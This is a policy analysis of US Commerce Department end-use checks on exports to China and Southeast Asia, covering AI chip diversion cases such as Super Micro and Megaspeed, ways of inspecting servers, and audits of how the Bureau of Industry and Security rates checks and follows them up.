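A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but its suppliers face extra requirements. They can no longer use license exceptions, so goods that once shipped under an exception may now need a license application. Before shipping goods that need no license, the supplier must obtain a statement from the company. According to Edwards, the statement gives the end use and the end user's name and address, and includes a promise not to use or pass on the goods in breach of the EAR. The supplier must also file an electronic export record for every physical shipment, whatever its value.

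A listing may hurt a company more by damaging its reputation than by adding paperwork. Commerce told GAO in 2003 that a listing raises a red flag and obliges exporters to take extra care. A supplier that can easily sell the same part to someone else may decide the listed customer is not worth the trouble.

To get off the Unverified List, a company must apply to BIS and show that it is legitimate and reliable. A single official, the deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, decides. The obvious way to satisfy that official is to undergo the check that failed, which again requires the host government's cooperation. The Entity List is harder to leave. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove it.

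When BIS announced the policy, it added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and ShanghaiTech University. BIS did not say which parties it had listed because of the Chinese government and which for another reason, such as a missing shipment. As Akin Gump observed, suppliers therefore could not tell which customers were 60 days from the Entity List process.

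### Whether the policy worked

*US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List in December 2022, soon after the first deadline passed, because it had been able to verify them. In January 2024, Kurland testified that BIS had completed more than 130 checks in China in the year since it announced the policy. BIS approved 62 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024.

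The timing suggests that the policy worked, but BIS had been able to verify some Chinese parties before it began. On the day the policy took effect, BIS removed nine verified Chinese parties from the Unverified List, including the drug manufacturer Wuxi Biologics. Seven of the nine had been on the list only since February 2022. Either BIS had confirmed that they were legitimate without the visits that Kurland said China was blocking, or visits had resumed before the policy began. If visits had resumed, the ordinary threat of the Unverified List may already have been working.

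The long gap also overlapped with China's strict Covid controls, which the government abandoned in December 2022. Those controls would have made site visits difficult even if the ministry had been willing to allow them, so visits were likely to recover somewhat in 2023 without any new policy.

The yearly totals combine mainland China with Hong Kong. BIS approved 146 verifications for the two in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when Kurland says the mainland was closed, so most of those that went ahead were probably in Hong Kong. In fiscal 2023 the total exceeded Kurland's mainland figure by about 100. The two figures do not cover exactly the same period or kinds of check, but checks in Hong Kong seem to have risen too, which Beijing's change of attitude would not explain.

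The policy probably helped. The increase from no checks to more than 130 is large, and the batch of removals just after the first deadline is consistent with companies and their ministry hurrying to meet it. It is unknown how much of the recovery would have happened anyway.

The fall in 2024 also has several possible explanations. BIS may have worked through its backlog or turned to other countries, or China may have become slower to admit officers. The totals do not show which, because they count the checks that BIS supervisors approved, not those the Chinese ministry allowed. Officers never made 23 of the approved checks, which the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General attributed to poor monitoring inside BIS rather than to Chinese refusals. BIS managers learned of the missed checks from the auditors.

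The number of visits also does not measure their quality. GAO found in 2004 that officials had counted visits as successes without having seen the goods. To judge the access China gave, one would need to know how much notice the companies had, whether ministry officials sat in on the interviews, how often officers saw the goods, and how many requests the ministry turned down or left unanswered.

### Access in Russia, Hong Kong and India

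In 2003 Russia was more open to US inspectors than China. GAO found that BIS did not have to notify the Russian government of a check, could inspect any type of item and had always obtained access, although state bodies sometimes wanted to approve a visit in advance. Twenty years later this openness had ended, and by January 2024 BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

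The two-step policy gave BIS little leverage in Russia. BIS was already denying applications to export sensitive items there, so a Russian company had much less to lose from a listing than a Chinese company did. BIS can no longer inspect in Russia, so it has to make its checks in the third countries that goods for Russia pass through, where other governments decide whether officers may visit.

Good access does not prevent diversion. In 2003, Hong Kong's authorities let US officials check any item without notice, yet GAO described the territory as a transshipment point, where goods change carriers on their way elsewhere, and as a conduit for illegal reexports of controlled US technology. Easy access does make diversion easier to detect. One BIS trip to Hong Kong in 2003 covered about 40 checks. In a case Commerce described to GAO without naming the place, a verification revealed that an end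 user was illegally diverting crime-control equipment to China, and BIS denied a later license application because of it.

US agents gained wider access to Indian facilities through negotiation. India had refused them entry to some sites, but in May 2003 it let them into every one they asked to see. In 2004 it agreed to steps against the spread of weapons and the diversion of US technology. In return, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, the United States eased its licensing for India's commercial space program and for power plants at safeguarded nuclear sites. Juster offered China a similar exchange that year, but access there later lapsed. US controls on China were becoming stricter at a time when India and Washington were building closer strategic ties.

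### China's objections

China's government accepted the 2004 understanding as part of a trade bargain in which it would admit foreign inspectors and its companies could buy more high-technology goods. In the 2006 statement, its Ministry of Commerce and BIS described the visits as a means of strengthening civilian high-technology trade.

The October 2022 controls made that bargain much less attractive. The day after BIS announced them, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance. She said the controls violated fair competition and international trade rules, and would also hurt American companies.

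Her complaint was about the controls, not the conduct of inspectors, but it also bears on inspections. A ministry that considers a restriction illegitimate has little reason to help enforce it on its own territory, particularly when the rules also cover resales between Chinese companies. BIS can reply that it cannot safely keep allowing sales of sensitive goods to buyers it has no way to check. Both positions are coherent, so the visits depend on how much each side wants the trade at the time.

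### The conditions on Nvidia's H200 chips

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on licensing exports of some very sensitive AI chips to China. It had presumed that it would deny these licenses, but now decides case by case if the exporter submits a series of certifications. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this change to Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, and to others up to a set limit of computing speed and memory bandwidth.

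The table sets out the main conditions. The last column is an inference about where BIS would have to look for independent confirmation.

| Condition | Who must meet it | Where BIS could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as described | A US laboratory independent of the parties tests a sample before export | United States |
| US customers have enough supply, and China receives no more than half the computing power of that product sold in the United States | The exporter certifies this and supplies data | Mostly the United States |
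| No military, weapons or blacklisted users, in person or over the internet | The exporter confirms this | Mostly China |
| Customer screening to keep out such users | The Chinese buyer describes its procedures, and the exporter submits them | China |
| A list of intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | The exporter obtains it from the buyer or another party to the sale | China |
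| Physical security at the buyer's site | The exporter describes it | China |
| No transfer of trained AI models to users not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees | A buyer that rents out computing power, with the exporter verifying | China |

The laboratory test is the strongest of these conditions. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first. The test shows what the chips can do when they leave, but not who uses them in China.

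The rule relies on assurances from private companies. The buyer tells Nvidia who its customers are, and Nvidia passes the information to BIS. Nvidia is legally required to be truthful and has a reputation to protect, but it also wants to make the sale, and it has no more power than BIS to search a Chinese data center.

Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". This allows end-use checks, but the rule does not require a visit to any site in China, before or after export. It also does not make a license conditional on the Chinese government promising access. An officer who wanted to inspect an H200 cluster in Shanghai would still need the cooperation of the buyer and the Ministry of Commerce.

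Individual licenses can add stricter terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing in February that the terms for Nvidia's AI chip sales to China were "very detailed" and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Reuters had reported the previous week that Nvidia had not agreed to some proposed conditions, including customer screening. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect limits on their use of the chips, Lutnick deferred to President Trump.

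In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent began in August, after China approved imports case by case.

In November, a *New York Times* investigation raised doubts about how well BIS had vetted the buyers. It found that two Chinese companies cleared to receive the chips had empty offices or unknown addresses, and ties to military suppliers under US sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) identifies one of them as New Matrix, a Beijing firm cleared to assemble H200 servers. A pre-license check is meant to catch warning signs such as an empty office.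 But because an assembler passes its servers on, even a successful visit to New Matrix would not have shown who ended up using them.

BIS's 90-day limit pauses for a pre-license check, so BIS did not have to hurry. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Waiting up to 60 days for a Chinese ministry to arrange a visit would have conflicted with that aim.

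The threat that helped to reopen China to inspections in 2022 may also be weaker for these chips, because it depends on the Chinese government wanting its companies to keep their American suppliers, and China is itself restricting these imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US licenses are understood to allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but that most of the chips must stay outside the mainland. To inspect the chips held outside the mainland, an officer would need permission from the government of the place where the data center is located.

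## Inspecting the goods, on site or by video

Suppose a company in Johor has bought 500 AI servers under a US license, and the company and the Malaysian government have agreed to a visit. The export control officer may have only a few hours in the server hall. The officer will learn most by arriving with a list of the machines that should be there and deciding on the spot which to examine.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a procedure for such visits. Bruna Avellar is an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The visit described below largely follows their proposal, which is not an account of what BIS officers do now.

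### A visit to a data center

The officer starts with the license, invoice and air waybill that the specialist has collected. The license lists the end user and the address, the invoice lists the buyer and the quantity, and the waybill shows where the carrier took the goods. If the waybill ends at a warehouse in Penang, the officer will want to know how the servers got from there to Johor. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the data center send an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the officer.

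The officer also needs a list of serial numbers from the manufacturer or exporter. A company that had sold 50 servers could leave them off its own inventory, and everything still in the hall would match it. BIS does not always have an independent list. License applications and export filings record quantities and end users, but they cover shipments over the years rather than what is in the hall today. The ordinary recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend them. Even a rough figure for how many servers should be there helps, because the officer can tell that a building with room for 100 does not hold 500.

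On arrival, the officer checks the hosts' identities against the names sent in advance, since someone at the site may be posing as someone else. In the Super Micro case, discussed below, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

In the server hall, the officer picks servers from the list, finds each one, and compares the serial number on its label with the list and with the data center's equipment database. Labels can be forged or moved, so the officer also looks for signs of tampering.

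A case with a correct label may not contain a working server. The officer can check that the machine is running and ask a technician to call up its serial number and its chips on a screen, but the data center controls what the screen shows. For stronger evidence, Avellar and Grunewald suggest attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored in it. Electricity bills are another check, since 500 working AI servers use far more power than 500 empty cases.

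The officer then interviews staff, preferably one at a time. A technician who replaces failed parts knows which racks are busy and whether any machines have left the building, and a manager knows who rents the servers and can produce the contracts. Interviews are the main way to learn how the servers are used during a visit. They depend heavily on staff answering honestly, although a lie may later help prosecutors.

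For each server inspected, the officer takes a photograph stamped with the time and place and saves a screenshot of the matching inventory record. The supervisor relies on these images when deciding the rating.

The trip report lists the serial numbers the officer verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and the follow-up the officer recommends. It should also separate what the officer saw from what the company said. In 2004, GAO found favorable ratings for goods that no agent had seen. A supervisor who required a list of verified serial numbers would have noticed these ratings.

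### How many servers to examine

An officer with an afternoon in Johor cannot examine 500 servers, but a random sample can be enough to reveal a large diversion. Suppose 50 of the 500 are missing. The chance that the first server the officer picks is present is 450/500. If it is, the chance for the next one is 449/499, and so on. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × …),

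with one fraction for each server on the officer's sample. The fractions change because the officer does not pick the same server twice, which is the main difference from the formula for choosing shipments. After 28 picks the product has fallen to 0.048, so the officer has a 95% chance of having found a gap. The table gives the sample needed for the same 95% chance when more or fewer servers are missing.

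| Servers missing out of 500 | Share missing | Servers to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 14 |
| 50 | 10% | 28 |
| 25 | 5% | 56 |
| 10 | 2% | 129 |
| 5 | 1% | 225 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 475 |

If each server takes three minutes, a sample of 28 takes just under an hour and a half, while a sample of 225 takes more than 11 hours. On a short visit, the officer can therefore detect the loss of a tenth of the hall's servers but will probably miss the loss of only a few. The size of the hall makes little difference when the share missing is the same. With 500 servers missing from a hall of 5,000, the officer would need to examine 29.

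These figures hold only if the officer chooses the sample. If the manager chooses it, a company that has sold 472 of its 500 servers can still present 28 genuine ones, and the officer will find no gap. The same problem arises if the officer follows the manager down the most convenient aisle or tells the company in advance which servers to have ready.

The officer should also draw the sample from the list of exported serial numbers, because a sample drawn from the machines in the hall cannot include a missing one. If the manager says a chosen server is away for repair or in a locked room, the officer should record it as unseen instead of picking a substitute. One such explanation may be true, but several in a sample of 28 would be a reason to look further.

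The calculation also assumes that the officer notices when a sampled server is missing. If the company has put replicas in place of the 50 missing servers, and the officer recognizes a replica only half the time, the chance of finding at least one with a sample of 28 falls from 95% to about 77%. If the replicas pass every inspection, a larger sample doesn't help, and the officer needs a better test for each server.

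### The Super Micro indictment

According to the March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025. He also allegedly made false statements to a US Commerce Department officer who was inspecting servers supposedly in storage. Prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China. The replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment.

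Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Despite Sun's plea, no trial has tested the prosecutors' account of the inspection.

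If that account is right, it matters that the servers were supposedly in storage. Stored servers have no power or network connection, so an officer who checks only their labels is relying on the evidence that is easiest to fake. The officer could instead choose a few boxes at random and ask staff to unpack the servers and switch them on. That would take longer, and the warehouse might not have enough power for many of them, but even a few working servers would be hard to fake.

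Sun allegedly lied to the officer, who may or may not have believed him. An inspection can be useful even if the officer is deceived at the time, because preparing a deception takes work and leaves evidence. The prospect of an inspection was a reason to make the dummy servers, and the Justice Department has released surveillance images that it says show Sun and a broker preparing them.

### Megaspeed: presence, ownership and use

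Even if an officer finds every server and confirms that it is genuine, the wrong company may own or be using it. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, raises these possibilities.

Doubts about whether Megaspeed's Nvidia chips were all on site arose because its imports did not match its data centers. By November 2025, the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC on its news pages. More than half came from Nvidia's Blackwell line, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. US officials also noticed that the imports did not fit the capacity of the data centers Megaspeed had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia said it had also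 inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the warehouse stock accounted for the difference.

BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the check without giving its result. The customs figures run for five months after the check, which could not have covered any chips that arrived later.

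Early in 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked for help in tracing Nvidia chips. They found empty racks and no chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The raid showed that the chips were not in those racks that day, but they could have been in a warehouse, in another of the company's data centers or in China. To find out which, investigators would have to match serial numbers at all the company's sites at about the same time, before anyone could move stock between them.

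An officer could have confirmed every serial number in Megaspeed's halls without learning who controlled the company. Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, according to *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

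An officer who locates the chips still may not know who is using them. Megaspeed rents computing power to the Chinese technology company Alibaba at many of its sites in Southeast Asia, according to MEXC. Such rentals can be lawful, and the chips stay where the exporter declared them. To find out who was using them, an officer would have to read customer contracts and billing records, and the customer named in a contract might be acting for someone else.

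No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The public evidence does not establish that its chips went to China, but the gap between what it imported and what visitors saw is large enough to need an explanation.

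### Inspecting by video

An officer spends days preparing and travelling for an inspection that lasts a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald examine several less demanding substitutes, two of which use live video. They rate both video methods as moderately effective, but less so than a visit in person.

For an inspection by fixed camera, the data center first sends the same documents as it would for a visit. It then installs cameras, each in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another's recording. Each camera stamps its footage with the time and place and holds a cryptographic certificate that identifies it. On the scheduled day, the inspector views the footage through an encrypted connection under the inspector's control, asks staff to do unscripted things in front of the cameras, saves images and writes a report.

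The company has to accept cameras inside a secure hall, which may also contain other customers' equipment. Once the cameras are in place, the inspector needs little further access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating cases, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

The main weakness of fixed cameras is that their video can be faked, because AI can now generate a convincing feed of a hall full of servers. A certificate tying the footage to a particular camera makes this harder, but a genuine camera can still film a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to deceive different kinds of sensor at once. Suitable cameras may also be hard to buy. The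 IAEA's are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they favor records the time and place.

Better cameras in the Johor hall would still not show anything the company kept in a building it had not declared. The IAEA had a similar problem in the 1980s, when its heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

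An auditor can inspect a site by video, directing an employee who carries the camera. The employee first films the outside of the building, then follows instructions to go to a particular row, open a rack or show a serial number. To confirm that the video is live, the auditor reads out a code for the employee to write down and hold up. The video includes signed data on time and place, and the auditor later compares the footage with the export and inventory records. Random sampling works much as it does in person, so an auditor could examine 28 servers this way.

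A video walkthrough requires no permanent equipment, so it suits a company that refuses fixed cameras, but staff still have to show the inside of the hall. If the host government did not object, a walkthrough could also take place at much shorter notice than a visit, leaving a cheat less time to prepare.

The drawback of video inspection is that the company holds the camera. The auditor cannot touch a server, feel whether it is blowing warm air, or see who is standing behind the employee who is filming. If the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, the company cannot rely on a prerecorded video, but the instructions offer less protection against software that alters live video. They do not expose a good replica unless the auditor has staff open it or show it working.

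### Recalling chips at random

Avellar and Grunewald also propose having owners send their chips to inspectors. BIS would first create a registry of chips and their owners. It would then draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, using an established courier. Staff there would check each chip against the records and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

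Inspectors don't need to enter the data center, but the company has to remove a chip from a working server. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to be a small burden, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could further limit disruption by lending the owner a spare while it examines the original.

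The burden depends on how much BIS wants to learn about each site. If the 500 servers in Johor hold eight chips each, the hall has 4,000 chips and would replace about 18 a year at that rate. If a tenth of the chips have been diverted, BIS would have to recall 29 to have a 95% chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones, which is more than the hall normally replaces in a year. BIS could spread the 29 recalls over many data centers with little burden on any of them, but it would then learn about the group as a whole and very little about Johor.

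The main weakness is that an owner could put the requested serial number on a different chip or send a replica. Embassy staff would need training to recognize both, as well as secure storage and a standard procedure for receiving chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The deadline is also less strict than it sounds. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a company that still had access to a diverted chip might get it back within 48 hours. A 24-hour limit would make this harder, and the courier's record of where it collected the parcel would also help. A recall works best against a company that has sold its chips to strangers and cannot get them back. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, which seems fair for that kind of diversion, but a returned chip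 doesn't show who was using it before the recall.

### Private auditors

BIS has too few officers to carry out many more inspections, even by video. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor letting BIS-accredited private auditors do some of the work. No such system exists yet. Auditors could visit data centers, direct walkthroughs and review shipping papers, and BIS could make an audit a condition of an export license. Auditors would also need access to some of the government's confidential export filings, which BIS could provide through a secure platform.

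The main argument for private auditors is that they could add inspection capacity that BIS lacks. Avellar and Grunewald argue that even the larger budget the administration has requested would not fully close the gap in BIS's resources. Private firms could hire inspectors as chip exports grew, without waiting for Congress to approve funding. The exporter or buyer, whose trade makes the checks necessary, could pay for them. Some companies might also admit a private auditor more readily than a US official, although a government that objected to American inspections could forbid private ones too.

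A data center that chooses and pays its own auditor creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports missing servers may lose the client, and others will notice. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance. The census may well be thorough, but Megaspeed chose who leads it. BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on exporters. It could also have its own officers repeat a random sample of the audits to see whether some firms had missed anything.

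It is also unclear who would be responsible for an auditor's error. Suppose an auditor approves a hall full of replica servers and the exporter then ships another 500 servers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under current rules, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller intended to divert the goods. An exporter could cite the clean audit as evidence it did not know. A careless audit might therefore be worse than none, because it would miss the diversion and make it harder to hold the exporter responsible.

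BIS could withdraw an auditor's accreditation after a serious error, or the law could make the auditor pay a penalty. Auditors would have little reason to spend an extra day opening servers if the penalties were too low, but good firms might refuse the riskiest sites, where BIS most needs them, if the penalties were too high. BIS could reasonably start by using private auditors for routine counts at established data centers and keeping its own officers for sites where someone already suspects diversion.

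## Rating the result and following it up

After an end-use check, the export control officer recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified. The specialist submits the recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The table gives the definitions from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, and adds invented examples about 500 AI servers sold to a data center in Johor.

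| Rating | Meaning | Example | Required follow-up | Time to submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user complies with the license and the rules | The sampled servers are in the hall, working for the declared customers | None | 10 days |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation | An invoice shows that the company sold 50 servers to a firm the license does not name | Watch List entry and an investigative lead | 5 days |
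| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | The office is locked and nobody answers emails | Watch List entry, and in some cases nomination to the Unverified List | 5 days |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses its internal Watch List to flag companies for closer screening when they appear in a license application. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether someone broke the rules and whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. Specialists described nomination to the public Unverified List as a normal step after an unverified check, but BIS's guidelines say only that some circumstances could warrant it.

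BIS's November 2020 written guide gives specialists ten days to submit a favorable result and five days to submit any other, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong. The guide is more exact about deadlines than the specialists were. The days run from when the specialist receives the officer's results, so a delay in the trip report does not count against the limit.

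An unverified rating can also cover missing goods. If 50 servers are gone and the manager says only that they are "at another site", the officer has not established what happened to them. An unfavorable rating needs some sign of a violation, such as the invoice in the table. A company with something to hide may do better to ignore the officer's emails than to let the officer in, because an unverified rating does not oblige BIS to open a lead.

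### What the ratings can measure

The ratings of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus were as follows.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
| Both | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

The rate of almost 20% that BIS cites as proof of effectiveness combines unfavorable and unverified results. The auditors' summary of BIS's letter calls all of these results "unfavorable", which implies that officers found signs of a violation in one visit out of five, when they found them in about one out of 18.

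Specialists chose these shipments because they looked suspicious, so neither figure measures how common diversion is overall. If their searches made an unfavorable result 10 times as likely as in an average shipment, the rate for the whole trade would be about 0.6%, and if 50 times as likely, about 0.1%.

Unverified checks add a separate uncertainty. A company may fail to answer because it is a front, but it may also have moved, gone out of business or been unable to get its government's permission for the visit. The violation rate among the 676 checks was 5.6% if none of the 94 unverified checks concealed a violation, and 19.5% if all of them did. This range assumes that officers were right about the other 582, but they would have given a favorable rating if they had been shown convincing replicas of the goods.

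The combined figure is also a poor measure of effectiveness. If a host government refused every visit, every check there would be rated unverified, and the program would look most effective by BIS's measure even though it could inspect nothing.

The unfavorable results alone support BIS better. They rose from 2 to 36 in a year while the number of checks nearly tripled, so officers found more to act on, whatever the cause.

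### From an empty office to the next license application

The value of a check to BIS depends on what its staff do with the result. Suppose the officer goes to the Johor address and finds the office locked. The building manager says the company left months ago, and emails to its director bounce. The officer takes photographs, recommends an unverified rating and suggests nominating the company to the Unverified List.

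The specialist should put the trip report and its supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Without the photographs and the air waybill, the supervisor cannot tell whether the officer went to the address on the shipping papers. If the company later says that the officer visited the wrong building, BIS may have no evidence to the contrary.

Such gaps were common in the Russia and Belarus files. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that 111, or 71%, lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system. When the auditors asked, specialists produced further documents for 79 of the 111, including invoices, contracts and emails they had kept elsewhere. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

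The 71% figure does not apply to all 676 checks, because the 157 were not a random sample. They were all 132 checks rated unfavorable or unverified, plus 25 favorable ones that the auditors picked by judgment. But records matter most for the checks not rated favorable, because BIS has to act on those. BIS's guidelines explicitly required only the trip report to be in the system, so many of the gaps may have broken no written rule.

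Once the supervisor has confirmed the rating, the specialist should put the Johor company on the Watch List. BIS told the auditors that this should happen within days of closing the check. The table shows how long this took for the 94 unverified checks.

| Watch List entry after the check closed | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In good time | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| 60 to 180 days | 0 | 20 | 20 |
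| 180 to 365 days | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More than 365 days | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| No entry | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 29 | 65 | 94 |

The longest delay was 706 days. Specialists made 19 of the entries only after the auditors asked whether the companies were on the list. BIS blamed the delays on the workload at the height of the new sanctions. The share of entries made in good time rose from 14% to 34%, even though specialists had more than twice as many unverified checks to handle in the second year.

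Even a two-month delay matters, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. If the Johor company's name reached the Watch List 60 days late, BIS could have received another application involving the company in the meantime and nearly reached a decision without seeing a flag. In 706 days, BIS could have processed 11 average applications, one after another.

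Even a prompt Watch List entry has a limited effect, because it only flags companies in license applications. If the Johor company orders network switches that need no license, there is no application to flag. The supplier cannot check the Watch List either, because it is internal. Nomination to the Unverified List is meant to close this gap, since that list is public and imposes extra requirements on suppliers.

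BIS seldom added companies to the Unverified List. None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 led to an addition, and only 8 of the 65 in fiscal 2023 did. Some of the other 86 companies may not have belonged on the list, but specialists told the auditors that they should have made nominations in 19 cases but had not. In one case, much like the invented one in Johor, a company that was supposed to take delivery in Hong Kong did not answer the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended nominating it, but nobody did, which BIS supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

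Before closing the check, the supervisor has the last chance to catch a missed step by confirming that the company is on the right lists. The auditors found that supervisors did not do this consistently.

Suppose a US exporter applies for a license to send the Johor company another 500 servers. If the specialist has put the company on the Watch List, the application gets closer scrutiny, and BIS can ask for a pre-license check or refuse the license. Otherwise, the reviewer may see only a customer that has received servers under a license before, in which case the officer's trip to Johor has no effect on the decision where it would have been most useful.

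Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a license for advanced semiconductors going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. More sales to Southeast Asia will therefore go through license screening, which makes a Watch List entry more useful for AI servers. But an entry covers known names, and the people behind the Johor company could apply under a new one. If the old file still held the director's name, the bounced email address and the freight forwarder's details, specialists would be more likely to notice.

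The auditors found that BIS had left companies unflagged. This created an opportunity for diversion, but the auditors did not report that any company had used it to obtain goods it should not have had.

### Opening an investigation

BIS did better with unfavorable checks, opening investigative leads for 31 of the 38 related to Russia and Belarus. BIS officials agreed that specialists should have opened leads for the other seven, and said that staff had taken other action instead or that oversight had been lacking. Each missing lead could be serious, because unfavorable checks are the rarest result and the most likely to concern a real violation.

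It is too early to tell how often leads end in penalties. The auditors had planned to examine whether BIS was prosecuting violations properly, but dropped that part of the audit. BIS had opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus during the period and closed only seven. A case usually takes four to five years to close.

A check can also come in the middle of an investigation, as BIS's June 2025 visit to Megaspeed did. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, after its monitoring raised concerns about diversion, and in May 2025 asked for records of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell says that Commerce suspended its administrative inquiry after the Justice Department requested the case, and accuses Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed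 despite warnings from other agencies. A criminal case can lead to prison sentences, which BIS cannot impose by itself. But if BIS holds back its own measures while prosecutors work, a suspected diverter may be able to keep buying for years.

### Checks left open in China and Hong Kong

In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported on the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Specialists had closed 543 of them. The other 99 were still open in the case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of these.

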